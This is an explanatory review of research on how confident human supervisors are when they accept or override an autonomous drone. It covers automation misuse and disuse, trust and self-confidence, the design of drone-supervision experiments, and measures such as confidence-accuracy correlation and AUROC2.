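# Operators' confidence when they accept or override an autonomous drone

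## The supervisor's choice and the confidence that goes with it

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software can fly a route, and in some systems change it, without a pilot working the controls. A supervisor, or operator, watches from a ground station with a map, flight instruments and perhaps a camera view, and may take control if something looks wrong. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues point out in *Avoiding automation surprise* that the law in many countries still requires a human commander who is responsible for the aircraft.

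Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, described the change from an active controller, who operates the machine directly, to a supervisory controller, who manages how much of the work is automatic and how much is manual. Supervising is not always less work, and many organisations want each supervisor to watch more aircraft. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, showed ten drone experts videos of delivery missions with 6 and with 12 drones, and one expert put the cutoff at four drones.

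At some points in a flight, the supervisor must either accept what the autonomous system is doing or proposes to do, or override it by flying by hand or imposing another action. Decision confidence is how sure the supervisor is that this choice was right, which an experimenter can ask them to rate as a number. It matters in the control room because a person who is sure of a wrong decision has little reason to check it.

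### An unexpected descent

Suppose a cargo drone is cruising level when its altimeter reading starts to fall. Its airspeed reading also looks too low for the engine setting. The supervisor did not order a descent or a slower speed.

The software may have begun a sensible descent for a reason the supervisor has missed, such as a message from air traffic control. Or the airspeed sensor may have failed and be reading too low, so that the software is lowering the nose to gain speed the aircraft already has. The supervisor should leave the drone alone in the first case and probably take over in the second, but the displays may look much the same in both.

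Grindley and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations, and asked each about two incidents. The pilots said they mainly noticed a change in the aircraft's state when it did something they didn't expect, such as descending when it should have stayed level. The system prompted the intervention in nine of the incidents, and four of those were failures of the air-data sensors, which measure quantities such as airspeed. The interviewers asked only for incidents that had ended without a crash or similar harm, so the sample cannot show how often supervisors get such decisions wrong.

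A pilot on board would have more information than a remote supervisor. The pilot can feel the nose drop. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) note in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* that the pitch of the engine gives a rough idea of its health and thrust. Vibration can reveal a fault, and the sound of air over the wings offers a rough check on a suspicious airspeed reading. A remote supervisor has none of these cues and has to compare one display with another, when both may depend on the same faulty sensor. Some of the interviewed pilots also described old or incorrect data that looked current on the screen.

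Bodily cues also have a drawback. One argument for recruiting video game players as supervisors, discussed by Wheatcroft and colleagues, is that people who have never flown will not expect sensations that a ground station cannot provide.

### Four ways the decision can turn out

The supervisor has two options, and either may be the better one. That gives four outcomes.

| | Relying on the system is the better option | Taking over is the better option |
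|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor accepts** | Accepting rightly: the descent is sound and continues | Accepting wrongly (misuse): the software is reacting to a false airspeed and the supervisor lets it |
| **Supervisor overrides** | Overriding wrongly (disuse): the supervisor breaks off a sound descent | Overriding rightly: the supervisor stops a descent that rests on a false reading |

The names for the two errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) ties both to a standard of rational choice, under which a person should rely on an automated aid when doing so raises gains or cuts losses, and otherwise should not.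 By that standard, a supervisor who takes over needlessly has disused the automation even if they then land the drone safely.

Real accidents are harder to place in the table. Wheatcroft and colleagues classify Eastern Flight 401 as misuse because the crew did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, monitored their altitude poorly and crashed in the Florida Everglades. Their example of disuse is Air France 447, which was lost in 2009 after ice in the air-data system produced conflicting airspeed readings and the crew ignored the automatic stall warning. But they also attribute the crew's failure to recognise the stall at least partly to information from the aircraft's systems. Ignoring a warning when the instruments conflict is different from habitually rejecting a reliable device.

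The frequency of each error also depends on how researchers count it. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students saw about 200 photographs of army terrain for three-quarters of a second each. They then saw an automated detector's answer before judging whether the photograph showed a soldier. The detector was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The estimated probability that a student would make an error was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. The researchers treated the first figure as misuse and the second as disuse, and concluded that people leaned towards misuse.

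That conclusion concerns error rates, and the total number of errors can show the opposite pattern. If the two figures are treated as plain frequencies, students using a detector that is right on 180 of 200 pictures would make about 5 errors of misuse (.27 × 20) and about 23 of disuse (.13 × 180). With a detector that is right on only 120 pictures, the totals would be about 22 and 16. So when the automation is good, needless overrides may be the more common mistake even among people who tend to go along with it. Also, an error on a picture that the detector got wrong may not come from reliance, since good camouflage can defeat both the student and the detector.

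### Trust, self-confidence and decision confidence

Everyday speech uses "confidence" for at least three different things, and research on automation has to keep them apart.

Trust is a general expectation about the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A supervisor who thinks "this autopilot has coped with sensor faults before and will probably cope again" is expressing trust. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit.

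Self-confidence is a person's general belief in their ability to do the task by hand, such as holding the aircraft level from the ground station.

Decision confidence is how sure the supervisor is that a particular decision is right. A supervisor who took over during the descent might rate their confidence in that choice at eight out of ten. Wheatcroft and colleagues argue that decision confidence comes from specific knowledge and reasoning about the decision, whereas trust rests largely on intuition.

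A supervisor can trust a drone overall but distrust it during a particular incident. One pilot whom Grindley and colleagues interviewed considered the aircraft and its systems reliable enough to trust overall, even when the radio link dropped out. Asked about an actual incident, the same pilot recalled not trusting what the aircraft was doing at the time because he or she did not know what it was doing. A questionnaire about trust in the system would capture the first judgement and could easily miss the second. Conversely, a supervisor who has little faith in a drone may be quite certain that leaving it alone is right on a clear day when all the instruments agree.

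### When people switch to manual

The best-known account of how people choose between manual and automatic control comes from work in the 1990s by John Lee and Neville Moray and by Victor Riley. People tend to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the automation, and to leave the automation running when their trust is greater.

Lee and Moray tested the idea with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. As Dzindolet and colleagues recount, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days and could put each of three subsystems under manual or automatic control. One subsystem failed occasionally. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in running the plant by hand. They tended to use automation more when they rated its ability higher relative to their own. In the dissertation reporting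 this work, Lee fitted a statistical model of trust and self-confidence over time, which accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers.

Those are high figures for psychology, but the model also included a term for each person's bias towards one mode or the other. Participants rarely changed their allocation within a session, even after a failure. Some of the fit may therefore reflect habit more than participants continually comparing their trust with their self-confidence.

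There is less evidence from drones, and it supports only half of the rule. Zhang and colleagues asked their ten experts to mark, on a scale from "manual only" to "automation only", how they wanted each of five parts of a delivery mission done. Higher trust went with a stronger preference for automation in three of the five parts: departure and flight en route, delivery, and return. Self-confidence did not predict the preference in any of the five. With ten people each contributing two data points to a regression, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the researchers estimated its statistical power at between 0.11 and 0.67. The experts also only watched videos and stated preferences, and never had to take control of a descending aircraft.

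### Why the rule is silent about sureness

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this line of thought into a mathematical model, and the model makes the gap easy to see. It treats the supervisor's preference for automatic over manual control as a quantity P that builds up in steps:

P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n − 1) + s × d + ε(n)

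Here d is the advantage of automatic over manual control, s sets how quickly new information displaces the old preference, and ε is random fluctuation, for instance from wandering attention. The supervisor's trust depends on beliefs about what the automation can do, and self-confidence depends on beliefs about manual ability. Both shape the preference. The supervisor chooses automatic control when the preference P rises above a threshold θ, and manual control when it falls below −θ.

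The model's output is a choice between two modes. It records the same acceptance whether a supervisor's d is far above the threshold or barely clears it. The level of P at the moment of choice does not help much either, because P has just crossed one of two boundaries that are equally far from zero. To produce a confidence rating, the model would need an addition, such as a rule that quick decisions feel surer than slow ones.

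The inputs, trust and self-confidence, are another problem because they are broad attitudes. An operator's confidence rating for a single decision also depends on the evidence available at the time, such as whether the altimeter agrees with the map or whether a message explains the descent.

People sometimes choose an option other than the one they think would work best. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, count knowingly picking the option with the lowest expected outcome among the sources of error. Some students in the terrain studies said they refused to rely on an aid because a reward ought to depend on their own performance. A person can hold that view firmly without being at all confident that their answer is right.

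### Two expectations about who will be surer

Should a supervisor feel surer after accepting or after overriding? Two lines of thought lead to opposite guesses.

The first starts from automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted by Dzindolet and colleagues. People follow the machine's output instead of checking the evidence. They may do so to save effort, because they think the machine has better judgment, or because they feel less responsible when it shares the work. In the descent, a biased supervisor sees the drone going down, assumes it has a reason and never compares the airspeed with anything else. The supervisor feels sure because they haven't looked for contrary evidence. Supervisors should then report more confidence when they accept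 the drone's action than when they override it. Wheatcroft and colleagues, who had 60 people supervise a simulated cargo flight, took more confident acceptance as some support for automation bias.

The timing of the machine's output may matter. The students who leaned towards misuse saw the detector's answer before giving their own. In related studies, students saw it only afterwards, and later chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine a reward. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81 per cent chose their own answers. A drone supervisor usually sees the aircraft act first, which is closer to the arrangement that produced misuse. The comparison is loose, because the first group responded to each picture separately, while the second made a single choice for a set of pictures.

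The second expectation is that operators will report high confidence when they override the drone. It comes from the trust and self-confidence rule. If people take over when they believe in their own ability, they should feel sure when they do. This is a natural reading of the rule, but it assumes without argument that confidence in one's ability implies confidence in a particular decision.

An example shows how much depends on that step. Suppose supervisors are surer of a decision when the gap between their trust and their self-confidence is larger, regardless of which is higher. A supervisor with self-confidence of 6 out of 10 and trust of 9 accepts a routine manoeuvre with a gap of 3. Then the strange airspeed reading cuts trust to 5, and the supervisor overrides with a gap of 1. The supervisor is surer when accepting, despite having checked the instruments and followed the rule exactly.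 A supervisor with self-confidence of 9 and trust that varies around 4 will usually be surer when overriding.

So a higher average confidence rating for accepted decisions would not by itself establish automation bias. Supervisors could equally be accepting the easy cases and taking over in the unclear ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires a record of whether each decision was right, and preferably of what the supervisor checked before making it.

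## Building the experiment: the flight, the options and the takeover

Records of real flights seldom show which decisions were right, because nobody sees what would have happened if the supervisor had chosen differently. Most researchers therefore design a flight and decide in advance what will go wrong. The Liverpool experiment by Wheatcroft and colleagues is a useful example of these design choices because it is simple and includes a confidence rating for every decision.

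### The flight

The Liverpool team recorded a 33-minute simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. They chose the route because it was short enough to repeat the session several times but passed through several kinds of airspace. Participants first read a briefing on the mission, the drone's abilities and limits, and standard aviation procedures, and practised on a short flight. Up to 20 people at a time then watched the recording on a projector. They sat apart and were told not to confer.

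The picture combined four displays:

- the view from a forward-looking camera
- a moving map with the route that the software had planned
- the six basic flight instruments, including airspeed and altitude
- a panel with the fuel remaining, the positions of the control surfaces and the state of communication with air traffic control

Some messages on the panel were colour-coded, with red for immediate action, orange for preparing to act and green for no action. The coding is realistic, but a red message gives away part of the answer.

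The flight had seven phases: taxiing, take-off, climb, cruise, descent, approach and landing. Each phase contained three events, one each of low, medium and high danger, for a total of 21 decisions. Spreading the danger levels across the phases was a good choice, because if all the dangerous events had come at the end, a researcher could have mistaken the effects of tiredness, or of the difficulty of landing, for effects of danger.

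All participants saw the same recording in the same order, so differences between them cannot come from different flights. The drawback is that events came about every minute and a half, while a routine cargo flight would probably require far fewer decisions. A supervisor who expects a decision that often is unlikely to be caught off guard.

Studies of real flights avoid that artificiality but give up experimental control. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) uses records from a two-seat light aircraft whose safety pilot faced real danger and could disengage the autopilot to fly by hand. But the flights took place to develop and demonstrate the technology, and the researchers only later used the data to study trust. Researchers working from such records cannot give every pilot the same events.

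### The options

At each event, the Liverpool participants chose one of three options. They could always let the autonomous system control the aircraft or intervene and fly it manually. Wheatcroft and colleagues do not say what the third option was or print any of the 21 events. If the third option was something like "ask air traffic control", it is hard to say whether choosing it counts as accepting or overriding the system.

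A short menu makes scoring easy. Someone guessing at random would get about 7 of the 21 right. But a menu can suggest an answer the supervisor would never have thought of. In the unexpected descent from the previous section, a supervisor who hasn't considered a sensor fault may suspect one after reading "fly manually".

How often accepting is the right answer also matters. If it is right at 15 of 21 events, a participant who accepts everything without looking at the instruments scores 15, which looks respectable. The Liverpool article does not report how many events had accepting as the right answer.

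In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 people ten videos of a delivery drone getting into difficulty. Six possible actions appeared each time, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The researchers think this was because rejecting everything could not resolve the situation. We can therefore infer very little from the low rate about how willing people are to override a machine.

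Participants with only one selectable action also felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. Having four or six actions rather than two made no difference. Faas and colleagues did not measure decision confidence, but a person who hardly feels that a decision was theirs may find it odd to rate how sure they were of it.

Researchers can also ask for a person's own view before showing them the machine's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), respondents first classified an aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's, then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from a human analyst or an AI. This order lets researchers see who changed their mind. The Liverpool team recorded only the final choice, so its data don't distinguish participants who weighed the alternatives before accepting from those who accepted without considering them.

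### Pausing the flight or letting it run

The Liverpool video stopped at each event. Participants then had 45 seconds to choose an option and rate their confidence in it from 1 (not at all confident) to 10 (extremely confident).

The best argument for the pause is that it lets researchers measure how confident supervisors are when they accept the drone's choice. In a live flight, accepting usually means doing nothing, so there is no obvious moment to ask for a confidence rating. With a pause, all supervisors decide at the same point with the same information, and they give a rating whether they accept or override.

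In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), 27 participants supervised a tracked ground robot exploring four simulated tunnels. The recording ran until the participant intervened by setting a waypoint, a place for the robot to go, which each person could do once per tunnel. Because the scenario kept running, the researchers could measure when people intervened. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced participants, some of whom said they had given the robot time to resolve problems itself. A design with fixed pauses would have missed that difference. But participants rated their confidence only in their interventions, not in letting the robot carry on, so the ratings can't be used to compare accepted with overridden decisions.

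A pause also alerts supervisors to problems they might otherwise miss. When the Liverpool video stopped, everyone knew that a decision was needed. In the simulator study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, participants had to notice problems themselves. Twenty-eight people without pilot training sat in a simulated cabin and identified ships while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. They could override its next waypoint at any time. In one mode, the automated pilot steered around the weapons range of enemy ships, but occasionally its calculation failed without warning and it flew straight into range. If participants did not reroute the aircraft, it took damage.

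A real descent also adds time pressure. An aircraft descending at 500 feet a minute loses 375 feet in 45 seconds, and a supervisor may not want to lose that much height while comparing instruments. In the study by Faas and colleagues, a sound announced the trouble, the video stopped ten seconds later, and participants then had seven seconds to choose. This restored some of the pressure, but participants did not have to notice the problem themselves. The Liverpool results probably show how well people judge when they have time to think, and may overstate how well the same people would judge in a live takeover. Wheatcroft and colleagues themselves suggest measuring how long decisions take.

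Researchers can also collect confidence ratings during a task. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), participants in virtual reality saw the ground from a simulated quadcopter and judged whether objects were targets. The colour of an aiming mark showed an AI system's advice. After each response, participants tilted a joystick to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, though these ratings were for decisions about targets rather than about who should fly.

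### What a takeover costs

In the Liverpool experiment, participants took over by choosing manual control as an answer, but they didn't then fly the drone. The recording continued in the same way whatever they chose, so even someone who couldn't fly a drone could choose manual control at no risk. The ratings therefore measure how sure participants were that manual control was needed, not how sure they were that they could fly the drone back safely.

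Participants also did not see the consequences of their choices, such as a crash after they wrongly accepted the drone's decision. Wheatcroft and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew their decisions had little real effect, and suggest telling one group in a future study that they are monitoring an actual drone. One advantage of leaving out consequences is that an early mistake cannot alter later events or put someone off the automation for the rest of the flight.

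In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) charged people for taking over. They recruited 400 participants, with an average age of 39, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each received $3 for half an hour, and high scorers had a chance of another $10. Half were told they were working with a robot and half with another player, but software made the choices in both groups.

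The game began with a search task. In each of five scenarios, the drone had to fly to location A or location B, which differed in weather and number of targets to photograph. Participants said which location they preferred, which one they expected the drone to pick and whether they expected it to succeed there. They then either let the drone decide or took over and chose the location themselves. They always lost points for taking over (three in the researchers' printed example). After seeing the outcome, participants rated the drone's skill, its risk tolerance and their overall trust in it.

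Two further tasks had three scenarios each. In one, the drone made maps, and the choice was between wide coverage and high accuracy. In the other, it fought fires of different intensity. Participants did not see outcomes in these tasks, because the researchers wanted to know how the beliefs they had formed during the search carried over.

Each participant met one of four versions of the software, which was either skilled or unskilled and either daring or cautious. In the search task, the skilled drone succeeded 100 per cent of the time in clear weather, 83 per cent in rain and 66 per cent in thunderstorms. The unskilled drone succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never otherwise. The software chose the location with the higher expected utility, where the utility of an outcome o was

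U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

The researchers set α to −0.2 for the daring drone, which gives large prizes disproportionately high weight. They set it to 0.8 for the cautious drone, which gives extra targets little weight.

People noticed these differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated skill at 0.52 on average for the skilled drones and 0.29 for the unskilled ones. They rated appetite for risk at 0.66 on average for the daring drones and 0.42 for the cautious ones. Beliefs about skill changed slightly less between searching and mapping, which both depend on taking photographs in bad weather, than between searching and firefighting (0.14 versus 0.17). Beliefs about risk changed less between searching and firefighting, where the locations again differed in risk, than between searching and mapping (0.16 versus 0.22).

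Belief in the drone's skill and belief that it takes risks both correlated positively with overall trust, skill more strongly. But a model that included trust, these two beliefs and the participant's own preference predicted delegation better than trust alone. Delegation depended largely on whether participants thought the drone's approach to risk matched their own. In the fitted model, complete agreement that the drone takes risks, compared with complete disagreement, multiplied the odds of delegating by about nine for people who preferred the riskier option and cut them to about a sixth for people who preferred the safer one. Participants who believed they had a human partner reported more trust, but how often they delegated did not differ significantly.

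The procedure gives each person 11 scenarios, but the analysis counts 10, with no explanation. This discrepancy is unlikely to overturn effects of that size.

An override may show a disagreement about goals. A cautious person can take over from a skilled drone because it flies with more risk than they like, without doubting its ability. Agbeyibor and colleagues saw something similar in their simulator, where a few participants kept overriding the search pattern because they liked choosing their own.

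If taking over carries no penalty, a participant who wants the most points should do it whenever their own choice looks even slightly better than the drone's, but if it deducts three points, their choice has to look better by more than three. Suppose success is worth 10 points at either location, and a participant gives their own choice an 80 per cent chance and the drone's 60 per cent. Taking over would gain two points on average and lose three, so the participant should accept the drone's choice even though they believe it is going to the worse place.

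Xie and colleagues did not ask for decision confidence, but a points penalty could distort it. The table illustrates how with six invented events, giving the best choice at each and the number of points by which it beats the alternative.

| Expected gain from taking over, before the price | Takeover is free | Takeover costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Accept, by 5 | Accept, by 8 |
| −3 | Accept, by 3 | Accept, by 6 |
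| −1 | Accept, by 1 | Accept, by 4 |
| +1 | Override, by 1 | Accept, by 2 |
| +2 | Override, by 2 | Accept, by 1 |
| +5 | Override, by 5 | Override, by 2 |

Without a takeover penalty, the average margin is 3 for accepting and about 2.7 for overriding. With the penalty, it is 4.2 for accepting and 2 for overriding. If people feel surer when the margin is larger, the penalty alone will make them look much more confident when they accept, even though their opinion of the drone has not changed.

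The wording of the question could reverse this. If the researcher asks how sure participants are that their own location was better than the drone's, average confidence in overrides should go up, because the only override left is the one with the largest gain.

A takeover with no penalty also biases participants' choices, because a real takeover takes effort and draws attention away from any other aircraft the supervisor is watching. It makes sense to set a penalty that resembles this real burden and to report it. It also helps to ask participants for their preference before they make the choice that loses them points, as Xie and colleagues did.

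### Fixing the right answer

In the Liverpool study, two expert drone pilots identified and verified the strongest answer to each of the 21 events. The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 1 for this answer key. Alpha measures how consistent ratings are, and its maximum is 1, so the two experts evidently agreed throughout. The article does not say whether they answered separately before comparing notes. If one expert checked the other's list, or they discussed each event, their agreement is weaker evidence for the answers.

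An expert key lets researchers judge a decision by what the supervisor knew at the time, which a key based on outcomes doesn't always allow. Faas and colleagues counted an action as right if the drone did not crash, a clear rule that needs no panel of experts. They scored only the first nine videos, because in the tenth every action led to a crash. Scoring by outcome works when the same action always leads to the same result. In the search task of Xie and colleagues, however, even the skilled drone failed in about a third of thunderstorms. Scoring by outcome there would mark many sensible acceptances as wrong, and a supervisor who was rightly sure that accepting was the better choice would appear overconfident.

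Jiang and colleagues assessed each intervention by running the simulation forward from the participant's waypoint and comparing how much of the tunnel the robot explored with how much it had explored alone. The robot did better alone in one of the four tunnels, and across all four, novices' interventions were not significantly better than no intervention. Of the methods here, this comparison comes closest to the standard behind the terms misuse and disuse, but it needs a simulator good enough to run the task both with and without the intervention.

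It also needs agreement on what "better" means. Agbeyibor and colleagues gave damage D and mission time T equal weight, dividing each by the largest value that any participant recorded:

score = (2 − (D/Dmax + T/Tmax)) / 2

They note that speed may sometimes matter more than the vehicle's safety when nobody is on board. If speed is given more weight, a cautious detour can go from being the right choice to the wrong one. The Liverpool briefing also set both safety and performance as goals, so a participant could lose a mark for balancing them differently from the two experts.

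Finally, the supervisor must be able to work out the right answer from the information available. Suppose the airspeed sensor fails during the descent, but the displays look the same as in a normal descent. If "take over" were scored as correct, supervisors could get it right only by guessing, and their confidence would be higher for right answers than for wrong ones only by chance.

### Who takes part

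The four Liverpool groups had 15 members each: video game players, private pilots, professional pilots and a control group with no gaming or flying experience. The professionals were airline-licensed pilots, instructors or military pilots. By comparing the groups, the researchers can examine whether flying experience helps, whether gaming experience can substitute for it, and how well people with neither perform.

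The game players were 22 years old on average and the professional pilots 46, so a difference in confidence between them could be due to age rather than skill. The game players were recruited through the university, and the pilots through flying clubs and other flying organisations in north-west England. Fifty-one of the 60 participants were men. With 15 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or more.

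Recruiting online gives much larger samples, but the participants have less expertise. Faas and colleagues designed their task so that participants didn't need to know about drones. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on one task, and its instructions list the three features to look for: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Giving everyone this list makes the comparison fairer, but the task leaves out most of what a professional knows. Non-pilots can also be the right people to study. Agbeyibor and colleagues, for example, were interested in crews who would fly with an automated pilot and no human one.

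Confidence may not rise or fall steadily with experience. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, people with moderate experience at 4.2 and experts at 6.8. A study that compared only novices with experts would have found little difference. But eight of the 27 participants gave no usable rating and only five were experts, so the dip in the middle may not be real.

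### Questions to ask of a new study

- At how many events was accepting the right answer, and what would someone score by always accepting?
- Did people rate their confidence after accepting as well as after overriding, and what exactly did the question ask them to be confident about?
- Did participants have to notice the problem themselves, and how many seconds did they then have?
- After taking over, did they have to fly the aircraft, and did they see what their choice led to?
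- What did a takeover cost in points, time or neglected work, and how does that compare with the real job?
- Could people have overridden because they wanted something different from the machine, or simply liked being in control?
- Who or what fixed the right answer, and could a careful supervisor have worked it out from the displays?
- If several experts wrote the key, did they answer separately first?
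- Would the participants plausibly do this job, and do the groups differ in age or recruitment as well as in experience?

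## Scoring confidence against accuracy

After the flight, the researcher has each supervisor's confidence ratings and a record of whether each decision was right. Comparing them can show both whether the supervisor is overconfident in general and whether the supervisor is more confident in right decisions than in wrong ones. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other, but the Liverpool study treats them as the same in its claim about video game players.

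### Three scores from two lists

Let c be the rating at an event, from 1 to 10. Let a be 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Over n events,

mean confidence = Σc / n

share right = Σa / n

overconfidence = (mean confidence / 10) − share right

A positive result means that the supervisor was surer than their record justified, and a negative one means underconfidence.

Dividing a rating from 1 to 10 by 10 is convenient, but the result is not a probability. Someone who answers 7 has not claimed to be right 70 per cent of the time. The lowest rating becomes 10 per cent, although a pure guess among three options would be right 33 per cent of the time. The point at which overconfidence equals zero is therefore arbitrary. Comparing people who used the same scale is safer than calling any of them overconfident, though even the comparison assumes that they understood the scale in the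 same way.

The confidence-accuracy correlation uses the two lists differently:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(A(1 − A))

M₁ is the average confidence rating on right decisions, M₀ is the average on wrong ones, s is the standard deviation of all the ratings (dividing by n), and A is the share of decisions that were right. The result is a point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one variable has only two values. It is positive when a person is surer of right decisions, zero when their ratings are unrelated to being right, and negative when they are surer of wrong decisions. Wheatcroft and colleagues calculated it separately for each participant and called it W-S C-A, for "within-subject confidence-accuracy".

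Here are two invented supervisors who each got seven of ten decisions right.

| | Ratings on the 7 right decisions | Ratings on the 3 wrong decisions | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 10 every time | 9 every time | 9.7 | +0.27 | 1 |

Ann's average confidence equals the share of her decisions that were right, but her ratings don't show which three were wrong. Ben is far too confident, yet his ratings correlate perfectly with being right, because the correlation depends only on whether his ratings are higher when he is right, not on how high they are overall.

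Ann and Ben would need different checks in a control room. A colleague who rechecked every decision rated 7 or lower would catch two of Ann's three errors, while also rechecking five good decisions, but would catch none of Ben's. A colleague who had learned to recheck Ben's 9s would catch all of his errors without rechecking any good decisions. The main problem is that Ben may never think to check a decision he rates at 9.

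Researchers can also correlate the totals across people to see whether more confident supervisors are more accurate. In the Liverpool study this correlation was .272, so total confidence accounted for about 7 per cent of the variance in accuracy, and an employer would gain little accuracy by choosing the more confident of two candidates.

### Why seven events are too few

The Liverpool researchers calculated the correlation over all 21 events and also within each danger level, where each person made only seven decisions. A score from so few decisions is fragile, as a hypothetical example shows.

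| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Decision | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The average rating is 8.5 on the four right decisions and 7 on the three wrong ones. The standard deviation of the ratings is about 0.99, and √(4/7 × 3/7) is about 0.495. The correlation is therefore 1.5 / 0.99 × 0.495, or about .75.

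If the first decision had been wrong and nothing else changed, the averages would be 8.33 and 7.5, and the correlation would fall from excellent to moderate, at about .42. Overconfidence would rise from +0.21 to +0.36.

If supervisors' confidence ratings fell on right and wrong decisions at random, the correlations between their confidence and accuracy would average zero. Individual scores would still vary, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of events. That is .41 for seven events and .22 for 21. The published standard deviations across the Liverpool participants were .44, .45 and .46 for the three danger levels, which had seven events each, and .24 for all 21 events. People's scores therefore varied hardly more than they would have with random ratings, so it would be unwise to hire or reject anyone based on one score.

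Averages over many people vary much less by chance. The mean correlation between confidence and accuracy for all 60 participants over the 21 events was .29, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an average) of about .03. So the participants, on the whole, had some sense of when they were right. For a group of 15 at one danger level, the standard error is about .12, which is large compared with most of the differences between the groups.

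If a supervisor gets every answer right, there are no wrong decisions to average, so M₀ does not exist and the correlation is undefined. The correlation is also undefined when every answer is wrong or when a supervisor gives the same rating throughout. An undefined score is different from zero, and entering it as zero penalises supervisors who made no errors. Excluding those supervisors removes the best performers from the sample.

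Some participants in the Liverpool study probably had undefined scores because they got all seven events right. Professional pilots averaged 5.47 right out of seven at low danger. If the events were equally hard and unrelated, about 18 per cent of people with that average would get all seven right, though fewer would if nearly everybody got the same event wrong. The degrees of freedom in the published analysis match 60 people with three scores each, so either nobody had an undefined score or the researchers substituted a value for those who did. It is unclear from the article which happened.

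Even a strong positive correlation between confidence and accuracy could arise because supervisors recognize which events are hard or because they sense when they are wrong. Some events must have been easier than others, and a supervisor who rates the obvious ones high and the baffling ones low will usually get a positive correlation without noticing any particular mistake. Those ratings are still useful because they direct attention to the difficult moments. To find out whether people can also detect their own errors, a researcher could take one event at a time and compare the ratings of those who got it right with the ratings of those who got it wrong.

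### Newer measures of sensitivity

Psychologists call people's judgments about their own thinking metacognition. Ershadmanesh, Gholamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, describe it with three quantities. Bias is a person's general level of confidence. Sensitivity is how well their confidence ratings distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. Efficiency is sensitivity adjusted for how well the person does the task.

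The point-biserial correlation measures sensitivity, but it also depends on the share of decisions that are right. Suppose a supervisor's confidence ratings average 1.5 points higher for right decisions than for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. If the supervisor is right half the time, the correlation is about .45. If the supervisor is right nine times in ten, it is about .29, although the ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones equally well in both cases.

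The area under the type-2 receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC2, avoids this problem. For each possible cut-off on the confidence scale, the curve plots the share of right decisions rated at or above that cut-off against the corresponding share of wrong decisions. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of .5 means that the ratings distinguish right decisions from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means that they do so perfectly. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the supervisor in the last paragraph has an area of about .76 in both cases.

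AUROC2 does not solve the problem of small samples. In the seven-event example, there are 12 ways to pair a right decision with a wrong one. The right decision has the higher rating in ten pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so the area is 11/12, or .92. Changing the first answer lowers the area to .71. AUROC2 is also undefined when every answer is right.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, used AUROC2 to study military personnel who search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. They analysed results from 36 people who stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four search sessions. Participants marked each object they thought was a target and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In three sessions, an automatic system circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected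 each cue. The other session had no cueing and was held while participants were still alert, at seven in the morning or six in the evening. The last two sessions began at about half past midnight and at seven the next morning.

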